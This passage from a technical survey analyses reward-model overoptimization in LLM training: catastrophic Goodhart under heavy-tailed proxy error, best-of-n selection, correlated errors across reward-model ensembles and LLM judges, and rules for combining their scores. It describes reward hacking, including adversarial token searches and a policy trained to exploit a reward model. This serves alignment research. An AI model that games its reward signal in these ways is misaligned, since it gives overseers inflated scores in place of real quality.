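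Theorem 3 of Kwa and colleagues extends the construction to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so some policy produces exactly the required mix of responses. Theorem 2 shows that bounding the KL divergence also bounds the mean of a light-tailed quantity, and that any gain in this mean goes to zero as the divergence does. Together, the theorems imply that if the true reward is light-tailed but errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, there are policies whose proxy reward goes to infinity as their KL divergence from the starting model goes to zero, while their true reward ends up no higher than the starting model's. Kwa and colleagues call this failure catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

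The theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. A reinforcement learning run can't reinforce a one-in-a-billion response it never samples. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training increases the reward and the divergence together, so the true reward could also rise. They expect the failure mainly when developers hold the divergence at a fixed target or apply a function with a maximum to the expected reward.

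Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, deliberately made the reward's tail heavy to test how this affects training. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on $\text{sign}(r)\,|r|^{\kappa}$, where $r$ is a small reward model's score and $\kappa$ was 1, 6, 8 or 10. A stronger reward model served as the gold reward. With the KL penalty and $\kappa$ above 1, the proxy reward generally kept rising while the gold reward rose and then collapsed. When they replaced the KL divergence with Rényi divergences, which more heavily penalize multiplying a response's probability by a large factor, the gold reward typically rose and levelled off. The power transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher. The collapse therefore came from the size of the extreme rewards, and best-of-$n$ on this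 single score would have chosen the same responses at every $\kappa$.

### What light tails guarantee, and when

The true reward $V$ and the error $X$ can be treated as two components of the proxy, each with weight 1. If they are independent, they are tilted separately, so $V$ gets its own factor $e^{V/\lambda}$ regardless of the error. This is the idea behind Theorem 4 of Kwa and colleagues, which states that when $V$ and $X$ are independent and light-tailed and $V$ has no upper limit, the expected true reward goes to infinity as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The theorem needs slightly more than light tails, as the exponential example shows. With an exponential error of scale 1, the optimum disappears at $\lambda=1$, and by then a Gaussian true reward has gained only 1. The optimum does not disappear in this way when the error is Gaussian.

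Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a threshold and ask for the average true reward among responses whose proxy exceeds $t$.

- In Theorem 5 the error is subexponential, and the tail of $V$ is lighter by more than a factor of $t$. As $t$ grows, the average true reward returns to its starting value. This is the single big jump with the error as the large term.
- In Theorem 6 the error's tail is so thin that $\bar F_X(t+1)/\bar F_X(t)$ goes to zero, and $V$ has a finite mean and no upper limit. The average true reward then goes to infinity.

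Theorems 1 to 3 hold without independence, but Theorems 4 to 6 need it, and Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate it. They give a counterexample in which $V$ is standard normal and the error is Gaussian with variance 4 when $V$ lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error averages zero at every value of $V$ and has light tails. But an extreme proxy score almost always comes from the noisy band, so the true reward of the selected responses can't grow. (The paper gives its limit as 0. It should be 1, because within the band a high total favours the largest $V$.)

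Unequal noise can even make selection harmful. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) show in *Whether or Where?* that if the proxy's error is Gaussian with a spread that depends on a bounded true reward, best-of-$n$ converges on the quality level with the noisiest scores. If bad responses have the noisiest scores, best-of-$n$ does worse than picking at random once $n$ is large enough. This happened in their simulations, in one case even though the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

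This kind of dependence between error and true reward may also explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues consider it the more likely cause because the reward models they tested looked light-tailed.

### Best-of-n under different tails

Best-of-$n$ can raise a response's probability by a factor of at most $n$, because a response can be selected only if it is among the $n$ draws. In the Pareto example, a policy can produce rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its responses with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Best-of-$n$ needs ten million samples to reach the same 1%, and its divergence is then about 15 nats.

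The best score among $n$ draws grows like $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ for a Gaussian and like $n^{1/a}$ for a power law with tail index $a$. Increasing $n$ from a thousand to a million raises the expected best score from 3.2 to 4.9 for a standard Gaussian, and from about 13.5 to 135 for the Pareto distribution with $a=3$. If one component has a power-law tail and the others are Gaussian, the gain from extra samples therefore comes almost entirely from the power-law component.

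Zhang and colleagues study the range between these cases using sub-Weibull scores, whose tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-(t/C)^{\theta}}$ for some constant $C$. A $\theta$ of 2 gives Gaussian-like tails, and a $\theta$ below 1 allows heavy ones. They prove that best-of-$n$ increases proxy reward by at most order $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$. With $\theta=1/2$, the gain grows no faster than the square of $\log n$. They conclude that best-of-$n$ avoids the severe form of catastrophic Goodhart under sub-Weibull rewards. The result doesn't cover power laws, although their gain is still finite at every $n$ if their mean is finite.

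A finite gain in the proxy doesn't guarantee a gain in quality. Gui and colleagues work out what happens to the true reward when it is bounded and the error is independent of it. A very high score can come from a good response with a large error or from a worse response with an even larger error. The outcome depends on how much less likely the larger error is.

For Gaussian errors, this penalty on the larger error grows with the score, so selection favors the best responses and quality keeps rising towards its maximum. For Laplace errors, which have exponential tails on both sides, the penalty is constant and quality levels off. For example, suppose half the responses are correct, a correct response scores one point more, and the error has scale 1. An extreme score then multiplies the odds of correctness by $e$, so accuracy stops at 73% however many samples one draws. For power-law errors,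 the penalty vanishes at extreme scores and accuracy returns to 50%, so if any $n$ beats a random choice, accuracy is highest at some finite $n$.

The advantage of best-of-$n$ over random choice can disappear very slowly as $n$ grows. For Student-$t$ errors, which have power-law tails with index $\nu$, it eventually shrinks like $n^{-1/\nu}$. In the simulations, accuracy began to fall within 512 samples for every $\nu$ from 2.5 to 6, but not for $\nu=30$. Errors with a technically heavy tail may therefore do no harm at any sample size a developer would use.

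### Correct and incorrect answers compete in the tail

For problems with checkable answers, one can compare the scores of correct and incorrect responses without assuming anything about an independent error. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-$n$ as a contest between the highest-scoring correct response and the highest-scoring incorrect one. With Gaussian scores, these two maxima are roughly

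$$\mu_c+\sigma_c\sqrt{2\log n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mu_w+\sigma_w\sqrt{2\log n}$$

where $c$ stands for correct and $w$ for wrong. With few samples the means decide the contest, and with many samples the standard deviations do. If correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers the larger spread, accuracy first rises and then falls towards zero. Setting the two expressions equal gives the approximate turning point:

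$$n^*=\exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

Suppose the mean scores of correct and wrong answers are one point apart, and correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is at about 7 samples if wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, and at about 270,000 if theirs is 1.2. A component that scores wrong answers erratically can therefore lower the turning point to a practical number of samples by widening their spread, even if it scores correct answers higher on average.

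Yano and colleagues scored 10,000 responses per problem with six reward models. They report average scores for three combinations of a mathematics benchmark and a response-writing model, for a total of 18 comparisons. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. About 71% of individual problems showed the pattern that leads to an eventual decline in accuracy. Overall accuracy still kept improving over the range they tested, so average accuracy can rise even when accuracy on particular problems collapses. With the smallest Skywork reward model, overall accuracy rose from 32.6% at 32 samples to 37.3% at 8,192, while accuracy on the subset of problems where sampling more did harm fell from 15.8% to 3.7%.

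### The tails of real reward models

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues made early measurements on two open reward models, one built on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with both models, and 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat with Starling alone. One of their tests, the Hill plot, averages how far the logarithms of the top $k$ scores exceed that of the next score down. For a power law, this average settles near $1/a$ as $k$ varies. On the Llama texts it didn't settle, and the scores looked roughly normal. On random tokens, the Pythia model's scores also looked roughly normal, but Starling's were ambiguous.

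Random sampling seldom reaches extreme scores, so they also searched directly for high-reward token sequences, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The best sequence they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would add about 13 nats of KL divergence while raising the average reward by less than 0.03. Catastrophic Goodhart requires enormous rewards for little KL divergence. The search found no such sequence, though it covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences.

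The newer reward models that Yano and colleagues measured look similar in this respect. They fitted several distributions to the scores of competition mathematics answers from Pythia 12B. For one reward model's scores on correct answers, a normal distribution passed a goodness-of-fit test 47% of the time, a Student-$t$ 53% and a skewed normal 74%, so allowing for asymmetry helped more than allowing for heavy tails. On answers from Llama-3-8B to two mathematics benchmarks, four of the six reward models had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores, and optimization pushes only towards high scores.

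Tail shape also varies between prompts. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, computed a Hill estimate for each of 500 prompts from 1,024 responses and found tails ranging from light to heavy. They scale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and call a tail heavy if many responses score close to the maximum, which is different from one response scoring far above the rest.

All these measurements depend on where the responses come from. Zhang and colleagues note that open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They then trained a model to attack a Skywork reward model by feeding it raw tokens, which can decode to nonsense. Under a KL penalty, the upper tail of the rewards became heavier than a normal distribution's. This shows that optimization can change the tail a developer measured beforehand, although a tail heavier than a normal distribution's isn't necessarily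 heavy in the formal sense.

A light-tailed reward is good evidence of light-tailed error if the error is independent of the true reward. In that case, let $m$ be a value that the true reward reaches at least half the time. Then

$$P(\text{proxy}>u)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,P(\text{error}>u-m)$$

so a heavy upper tail in the error would show up in the proxy. Without independence the two can cancel. Suppose all scores lie between −10 and 10, but a few responses are so harmful that their true reward is −1,000. The scores are light-tailed, yet the error on those responses is at least 990. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation possible but unusual.

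Even if the tails really are light, the top-scoring responses may not be good. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, the top eighth of responses by score was correct less often than the average response, and all six involved writing code. One of the six used a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, from the same family as the one that had looked light-tailed in 2024. Choosing the best of 32 coding responses by this model's score lowered accuracy by 16.5 percentage points compared with taking a single response.

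Gui and colleagues also tested which measurements could predict where limiting $n$ would help. The spread of the upper score tail did worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.36 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.98 for the correctness of the top-scoring responses and 0.97 for ordinary ranking accuracy, but both of these measurements require responses whose correctness is already known, not just their scores.

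## How much does averaging reward models help when they share errors?

Selection acts on any error in the combined score, so a developer may try to reduce that error first by averaging several reward models. Averaging helps less when the models share more of their error.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose $J$ reward models estimate the same true reward $q$ on a common scale. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write the score of member $j$ as

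$$r_j(x,y)=q(x,y)+b_j(x)+e_j(x,y)$$

The offset $b_j(x)$ is the model's arbitrary zero point for the prompt, which doesn't affect the ranking by mean score. The term $e_j$ varies between responses and averages zero. In the simplest case it has a shared part $c$, which is the same for all members, and an individual part $u_j$, with all the parts independent of one another. The error of the mean is then

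$$\bar e=c+\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}u_j,\qquad \mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}$$

Extra members shrink the individual term and leave the shared one alone.

If each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$, the correlation between two members' errors is $\rho=\mathrm{Var}(c)/\sigma^2$. Substituting this gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e)=\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{J}\right)=\frac{\sigma^2}{J_{\text{eff}}},\qquad J_{\text{eff}}=\frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

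$J_{\text{eff}}$, the effective number of members, is the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance. The formula also holds when some pairs of models are more correlated than others, with $\rho$ as the average correlation over all pairs, because the variance of a sum depends only on the total of the variances and covariances.

At $\rho=0.5$, five members count as 1.67 independent members, ten as 1.82 and a hundred as 1.98. The total never exceeds $1/\rho=2$, however many are added. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives the same ceiling for the accuracy of combined experts. In its Gaussian model, if each expert is right 84% of the time, five independent experts are right 99% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, five are right 90% of the time, and adding more never raises this above 92%.

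Replacing the mean with another aggregation rule doesn't remove the shared error either. Any rule whose output rises by $a$ when every score rises by $a$ passes a shared error on in full. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) points this out for the mean, the median and the trimmed mean. It is also true of the minimum.

### How far selection can exploit the remaining error

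The variance describes a typical response, but best-of-$n$ looks for an exceptional one. Afrin and Shihab therefore bound the overstatement of the selected response, meaning its mean score minus its true reward. Leaving out the prompt offset, the expected overstatement is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log n}$$

Here $v$ measures the spread of the mean error, and equals its variance if the errors are Gaussian. (Afrin and Shihab write $K$ for the number of responses.)

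The proof is short. The selected response's error can't exceed the largest error $z_i$ among the $n$ responses. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$\mathbb{E}\max_i z_i\le\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\max_i z_i}\le\frac1\lambda\log\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda z_i}\le\frac{\log n}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda v}{2}$$

The middle step holds because the largest of $n$ positive numbers is at most their sum. The last step uses the tail assumption covered under the next heading. Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2\log n/v}$ gives the bound. The errors of different responses needn't be independent.

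The table applies it to best-of-64, where each member's error has variance 1. The last column gives the exact average overstatement when the errors and true rewards are Gaussian and the true reward also has variance 1.

| Ensemble | Variance of the mean error | Bound on overstatement | Average in the Gaussian case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member | 1.0 | 2.88 | 1.66 |
| Five independent members | 0.2 | 1.29 | 0.43 |
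| Five members, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.11 |
| Unlimited members, $\rho=0.5$ | 0.5 | 2.04 | 0.96 |

Averaging five correlated reward models instead of using one lowers the bound by 0.65, and adding more models lowers it by at most another 0.19 in total.

An ensemble selecting from $n^{J_{\text{eff}}}$ responses has the same bound as a single model selecting from $n$. For a single model and 64 responses, that bound is 2.88. Five independent members reach it at about a billion responses, and five members with $\rho=0.5$ reach it at 1,024.

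Regret is the gap in true reward between the best available response and the selected one. Its expected value is also bounded, by $2\sqrt{2v\log n}$, though this bound is usually loose. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and sample count with Gaussian errors, using 50,000 prompts for each. The largest error among the responses was at most 79% of its bound, the overstatement of the selected response's reward was at most 56% of its bound, and regret was at most 12% of its bound.

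### The assumption about tails

The bound requires sub-Gaussian errors, which means that for every $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{\lambda\bar e}\le e^{\lambda^2 v/2}$$

The assumption is that the tails of the mean error are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance $v$. Afrin and Shihab assume this for every weighted combination of the members' errors, but measuring the variance doesn't establish it. If a developer knows only the variance, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{nv}$, because the largest error is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors. For five members at $\rho=0.5$ and 64 responses, that is 6.2 instead of 2.23. With power-law errors, the largest error does grow like a power of $n$, and the effective number of members is then a poor guide to the responses that win.

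Scores with a fixed range offer a way around the assumption. If no error exceeds $c$ in size, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the selected response's error is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log(n/\delta)}+\frac c3\log(n/\delta)$$

where $v$ is now an ordinary variance that one can estimate. Afrin and Shihab tried this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. With 80 pairs of responses, the allowance for estimation error in the variance was about 0.61, while the estimated variance itself had a median of 0.017. In all 855 settings the guarantee was no better than the limit that the score range already imposed. They calculate that it would take about 100,000 pairs to measure so small a variance precisely. More pairs wouldn't rescue this formula at their settings, though. With 32 responses, $c=2$ and $\delta=0.025$, the second term alone is 4.8, more than twice the largest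 possible error.

The guarantee is even harder to apply to reinforcement learning. Afrin and Shihab extend it to searches in which earlier scores influence later responses, but only if the errors still average zero and stay sub-Gaussian given the search history. A policy in training tends to move towards responses that the reward models overrate, which can violate this condition.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

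Members of an ensemble disagree when their scores for a response differ, and the natural measure is the average squared distance from their mean. The shared error raises every score equally and drops out. If the members have the same prompt offset, the expected disagreement is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho)$$

For five members with $\sigma^2=1$, independent errors give a disagreement of 0.8 and an error variance of 0.2 for the mean. At $\rho=0.9$, the disagreement falls to 0.08, but the mean's error variance rises to 0.92. The second ensemble looks more certain but is much less reliable, so a penalty on disagreement can't catch an error that every member makes.

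A cleverer statistic wouldn't help, because the scores don't contain the information. Take any function $h(x,y)$ that averages zero over the responses to a prompt, add it to the true reward, and subtract it from every member's error:

$$q'=q+h,\qquad e_j'=e_j-h,\qquad q'+b_j+e_j'=q+b_j+e_j$$

Suppose every reward model in an ensemble gives detailed answers two extra points. Detailed answers may really be two points better, or the models may share a bias towards detail. Both explanations predict the same score for every response, so collecting more scores from these models can't show which is correct.

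### Outside anchors

To measure a shared error, a developer needs a way to judge quality from outside the ensemble, such as human ratings, unit tests for code or answer keys for mathematics. Researchers often use a stronger reward model outside the ensemble, but its mistakes create another problem.

Suppose the anchor reports $q+\eta$, where $\eta$ is its own error, with variance $\tau^2$. The measured error of member $j$ becomes $e_j-\eta$. The same $\eta$ enters every member's measured error, so it looks just like a shared error:

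$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta,\;e_k-\eta)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)+\tau^2$$

For example, suppose five members have independent errors of variance 1, and the anchor's error also has variance 1. Each measured error then has variance 2, and each pair has covariance 1. The measured correlation is 0.5, so the five members appear equivalent to 1.67 independent ones, even though all five are independent.

This calculation assumes that the anchor's error is independent of the members' errors. If the anchor shares their bias towards detail, the subtraction removes that bias from the measurement, so the ensemble looks better than it is.

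Two anchors can fix the first problem. The developer measures one member's error against the first anchor and another's against the second. If the anchors' errors are independent of each other and of the members' errors, then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(e_j-\eta_1,\;e_k-\eta_2)=\mathrm{Cov}(e_j,e_k)$$

Afrin and Shihab simulated four reward models whose errors had a correlation of $\rho=0.5$, so the true variance of the mean error was 0.625. Estimates of this variance using a single anchor were 0.871, 1.121 and 1.626 when the variance of the anchor's noise was 0.25, 0.5 and 1, respectively. With two anchors, the estimates were 0.622, 0.623 and 0.623.

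Independent anchors are hard to find outside a simulation. Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Mistral. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on GSM8K and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where the two tended to prefer opposite responses. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine language models mark other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after controlling for the marked models' accuracy. An answer key and a reward model are a more credible pair of independent anchors than two language models.

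### Tests on real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also averaged real reward models and selected the best of 32 responses by the mean score. Their four-member ensemble combined two DeBERTa models, one Gemma and one Mistral. A separate Llama reward model served as the anchor. The four members counted as 1.56 on responses from one small language model and 1.49 on those from another. Noise in the anchor probably lowered both figures.

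Compared with a single DeBERTa model, the ensemble cut overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 for the first response-writing model and from 1.27 to 0.69 for the second. Regret fell by less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. This comparison does not separate the effect of ensemble size from the effect of using different models.

A second test on GSM8K separated the two effects by comparing all 31 subsets of five reward models, using the answer key to measure quality. Averaging all five raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points over the average for a single model, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. It also reduced overstatement by 0.107 on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. But the five-model average still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although about 37% had at least one correct answer among their 32 responses. The small model that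 wrote the responses got only 3% of them right, so correct answers were rare even on those problems.

### How correlated are language models' errors?

These audits used small, older reward models. Larger studies have compared how language models judge other models' work or answer the same questions. The correlations they found don't transfer directly to reward models, but many developers now use language model judges to produce rewards.

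Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both missed a multiple-choice question. Pairs did so 60% of the time across 71 models on one leaderboard, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time across 349 models on another, where it would give 13%. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question in a legal benchmark chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions and the best single model on 90.5%, though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

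Other studies report correlations that we can put into the formula for $J_{\text{eff}}$. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges which of two responses was better. Fortuna and Bertalanič studied rough numerical estimates, such as guesses at quantities nobody can look up. These estimates are continuous, like reward scores. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three commercial models.

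| Models | Average error correlation | Effective number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 judges from 7 families | 0.39 | 2.2 | Kohli |
| 10 open-weight judges (5 models, 2 prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 | Hossain and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges | 0.56 | 1.4 | Hossain and colleagues |
| 30 estimates from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
| 30 estimates from different models | 0.59 | 1.65 | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
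| GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 | *The Oracle's Fingerprint* |

Asking one model many times barely helped in this data. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced error by a median of 1.7% compared with a single answer. If the errors had cancelled, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

If the scores of nine reward models were as correlated as the votes of Kohli's nine judges, and each had an error variance of 1, averaging them would lower the bound on overstatement for best-of-64 from 2.88 for a single model to 1.95. Averaging nine independent models would lower it to 0.96, so the correlation would remove about half of the expected improvement.

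Two studies checked whether noise in the answer key could explain these correlations, as a noisy anchor would. When Kohli limited the analysis to items on which at least 80% of the human annotators agreed, the effective number rose only from 2.18 to 2.67. When Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped between 1% and 10% of their reference labels, the average correlation rose slightly, from 0.208 to 0.226, as the anchor argument predicts. Neither check rules out systematic mistakes in the labels.

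### Do different model families help?

Using models from different companies does surprisingly little to reduce shared errors. In Kohli's panel, the correlation was only about 0.05 higher for pairs from the same family than for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of judges from 2.18 to 1.93. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different providers and 0.40 between three Gemini models.

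Accuracy appears to matter more than a shared developer. Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each one only with models from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. In Kim and colleagues' regression on the 71-model leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2 percentage points, while agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. On the larger leaderboard, higher accuracy had the smallest effect, at 5 points, compared with 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture.

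Using a different kind of judge doesn't guarantee independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of judge. The language models repeated nearly all of the main decision model's confident errors.

Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. Hossain and colleagues measured a correlation of only 0.07 between frontier and open-weight judges, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%, and a panel of just the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached 93.3%. On a safety dataset, where the frontier judges were much less accurate, the mixed panel was the most accurate. Weak judges may make independent errors, but they also make more errors,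 which the effective number doesn't account for.

For trained reward models, the choice of base model may matter more than these results suggest. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma differ systematically in their values. The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on both bases and controlled for the preference data. Reward models built on a single base would share that base's biases, and combining bases could partly cancel them. Changing only the random seed helps less. Hossain and colleagues trained two judges that differed only in their seed, and adding the second to the panel raised the effective number by 0.11.

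An average correlation can also hide shared errors that make the majority wrong. Hossain and colleagues kept the judges' votes fixed and reversed the reference label on 20% of the pairs. They chose pairs on which judges with a strong position bias (a preference for whichever response comes first, or second) had voted against the new label. The majority was wrong on nearly all of these pairs. Yet the average correlation between votes, coded as for or against the reference label, fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which made the panel look almost twice as independent.

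## Should an ensemble use the mean, the minimum or an uncertainty penalty?

No common aggregation rule removes an error that every member shares, so the choice between rules depends on the errors that members make separately. If those errors are independent and roughly Gaussian, the mean is the most accurate rule. If a single member sometimes badly overrates a response, the minimum, the median or a penalty on disagreement protects against this error better than the mean does. However, these rules discard information, and all except the median can reject good responses.

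### Five rules

Suppose $J$ members give a response the scores $r_1,\dots,r_J$, with mean $\bar r$ and variance

$$s^2=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(r_j-\bar r)^2$$

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar r$ |
| Median | the middle score |
| Minimum | $\min_j r_j$ |
| Variance penalty | $\bar r-\lambda s^2$ |
| Standard-deviation penalty | $\bar r-c\,s$ |

In this section, $\lambda$ is the weight of the variance penalty, not the KL coefficient. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues tried the mean, the median, the minimum and the standard-deviation penalty with $c=1$.

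Doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation, so the coefficient $c$ does not need to be retuned when the scale of the scores changes. The variance quadruples, however, so a value of $\lambda$ that suits one set of reward models may be far too strong for another with larger scores.

### One member gets it wrong

A simple test is to let one member score a worthless response at $x$ while the other $J-1$ correctly score it at zero. The mean is then $x/J$, and the median (with at least three members) and the minimum are both zero. The variance is $x^2/J$, so the penalized scores are

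$$\bar r-\lambda s^2=\frac{x}{J}\,(1-\lambda x),\qquad \bar r-c\,s=\frac{x}{J}\,\big(1-c\sqrt J\big)$$

The variance penalty turns the score negative once a single member's overestimate $x$ exceeds $1/\lambda$. Smaller errors still raise the score, by at most $1/(4\lambda J)$. With the standard-deviation penalty, the size of the error doesn't affect whether the score rises or falls. An overestimate by a single member lowers the score if $c$ is above $1/\sqrt J$, which is 0.45 for five members, and raises it if $c$ is below that.

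The table shows the combined score for five members when four of them score the response at zero, with $\lambda=0.5$ and $c=1$. The last column reverses the test by making one member's score wrongly low.

| Rule | Fifth member gives 1 | Fifth member gives 10 | Fifth member gives −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 2 | −2 |
| Median | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Variance penalty | 0.1 | −8 | −12 |
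| Standard-deviation penalty | −0.25 | −2.5 | −6.5 |

Some papers, including the one by Coste and colleagues, divide by $J$ instead of $J-1$ when computing the variance. With five members, this moves the thresholds from $x=2$ to $x=2.5$ and from $c=0.45$ to $c=0.5$.

The median does best here because it ignores a single faulty member, whether that member scores too high or too low. But it fails once three of the five err in the same direction, whereas the minimum gives a bad response a high score only if all five overrate it.

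### Heavy tails

The number of members that must be wrong together matters most when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose each member's error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-a}$, independently of the others. The minimum exceeds $t$ only if every member does, so

$$P(\text{min}>t)=\big(t^{-a}\big)^J=t^{-aJ}$$

Taking the minimum therefore multiplies the tail exponent by $J$, while averaging leaves it unchanged, as calculated earlier. The median of five errors is large only if at least three of them are large, so taking the median multiplies the exponent by 3.

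With $a=3$, a single member's error exceeds 10 once in 1,000 responses. The error of the mean of five members exceeds 10 about once in 17,000 responses, that of the median once in 100 million, and that of the minimum once in $10^{15}$. In best-of-$n$, raising $n$ from a thousand to a million multiplies the largest error of the mean by about 10 and that of the minimum by only 1.6.

A variance penalty gives the same protection. The gap between the mean and the lowest score is at most proportional to $s$, while the penalty grows with $s^2$, so the penalized score can exceed the minimum by at most a fixed amount. For five members and $\lambda=0.5$, that amount is 1.6. The penalized score can therefore be extremely high only if all five members give extremely high scores.

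The minimum helps much less when errors are Gaussian. With such light tails, a very high mean already requires every member to give a high score. The minimum is also a noisier estimate for ordinary responses. If five members have independent Gaussian errors of variance 1, the error variance is 0.20 for the mean, 0.29 for the median and 0.45 for the minimum. The median of five members is therefore about as accurate as the mean of 3.5, and the minimum about as accurate as the mean of 2.2.

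All of this assumes that the ensemble members' errors are independent. Taking the minimum doesn't reduce an error that all members share, and the penalties can't detect it. If the shared error has a power-law tail with exponent 3, the tail exponent of the minimum can't exceed 3, however many members there are.

### What the minimum costs

If an ensemble uses the minimum, one wrongly low score is enough to reject a good response. If each member independently fails a good response 5% of the time, the minimum rejects it 23% of the time with five members and 40% of the time with ten.

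How much this matters depends on how many good responses there are. If there is only one, the ensemble rejects it almost a quarter of the time. If best-of-$n$ has four good candidates and the mistakes are independent, the ensemble rejects all four only about 0.3% of the time. But the mistakes may not be independent, since a member that gives low scores to a particular style can reject every good response written in it.

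In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue that scoring responses too low during training is better in the long run than scoring them too high. They still advise against optimizing the worst case alone, because it tends to produce mediocre performance everywhere and depends heavily on which reward models the developer includes. It also wastes good information if the main reward model is nearly right. Their objective is a weighted average of the policy's expected reward under the main model and under the least favourable model in the set.

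The objective, as Yan and colleagues write it, averages each member's scores over responses and then takes the minimum of those averages. This is milder than taking the minimum for each response. Suppose one member scores two responses 4 and 0, and another scores them 0 and 4. Both members average 2, so the minimum of the averages is 2. Taking the minimum for each response gives 0 both times.

The minimum also needs members with a common zero point, as the small example near the start showed, and so do the penalties. Suppose two members have offsets of +5 and −5. Before the offsets, they score response A at 1 and 0, and response B at 0 and 1, so the two responses have the same mean and the same disagreement. With the offsets, A gets 6 and −5, a variance of 60.5, and B gets 5 and −4, a variance of 40.5. The penalty favours B only because the member with the low offset prefers it. *RewardUQ*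 (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models, therefore treats centring the rewards around zero as a crucial step that practitioners often miss.

### One formula for three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all versions of one formula. They imagine an adversary who reweights the members to make a response look as bad as possible. The adversary chooses weights $q_j$ that sum to one, and pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between those weights and equal weights. The resulting score is

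$$\tilde r=\min_q\Big\{\sum_j q_j r_j+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\text{equal})\Big\}=-\beta\log\Big(\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}e^{-r_j/\beta}\Big)$$

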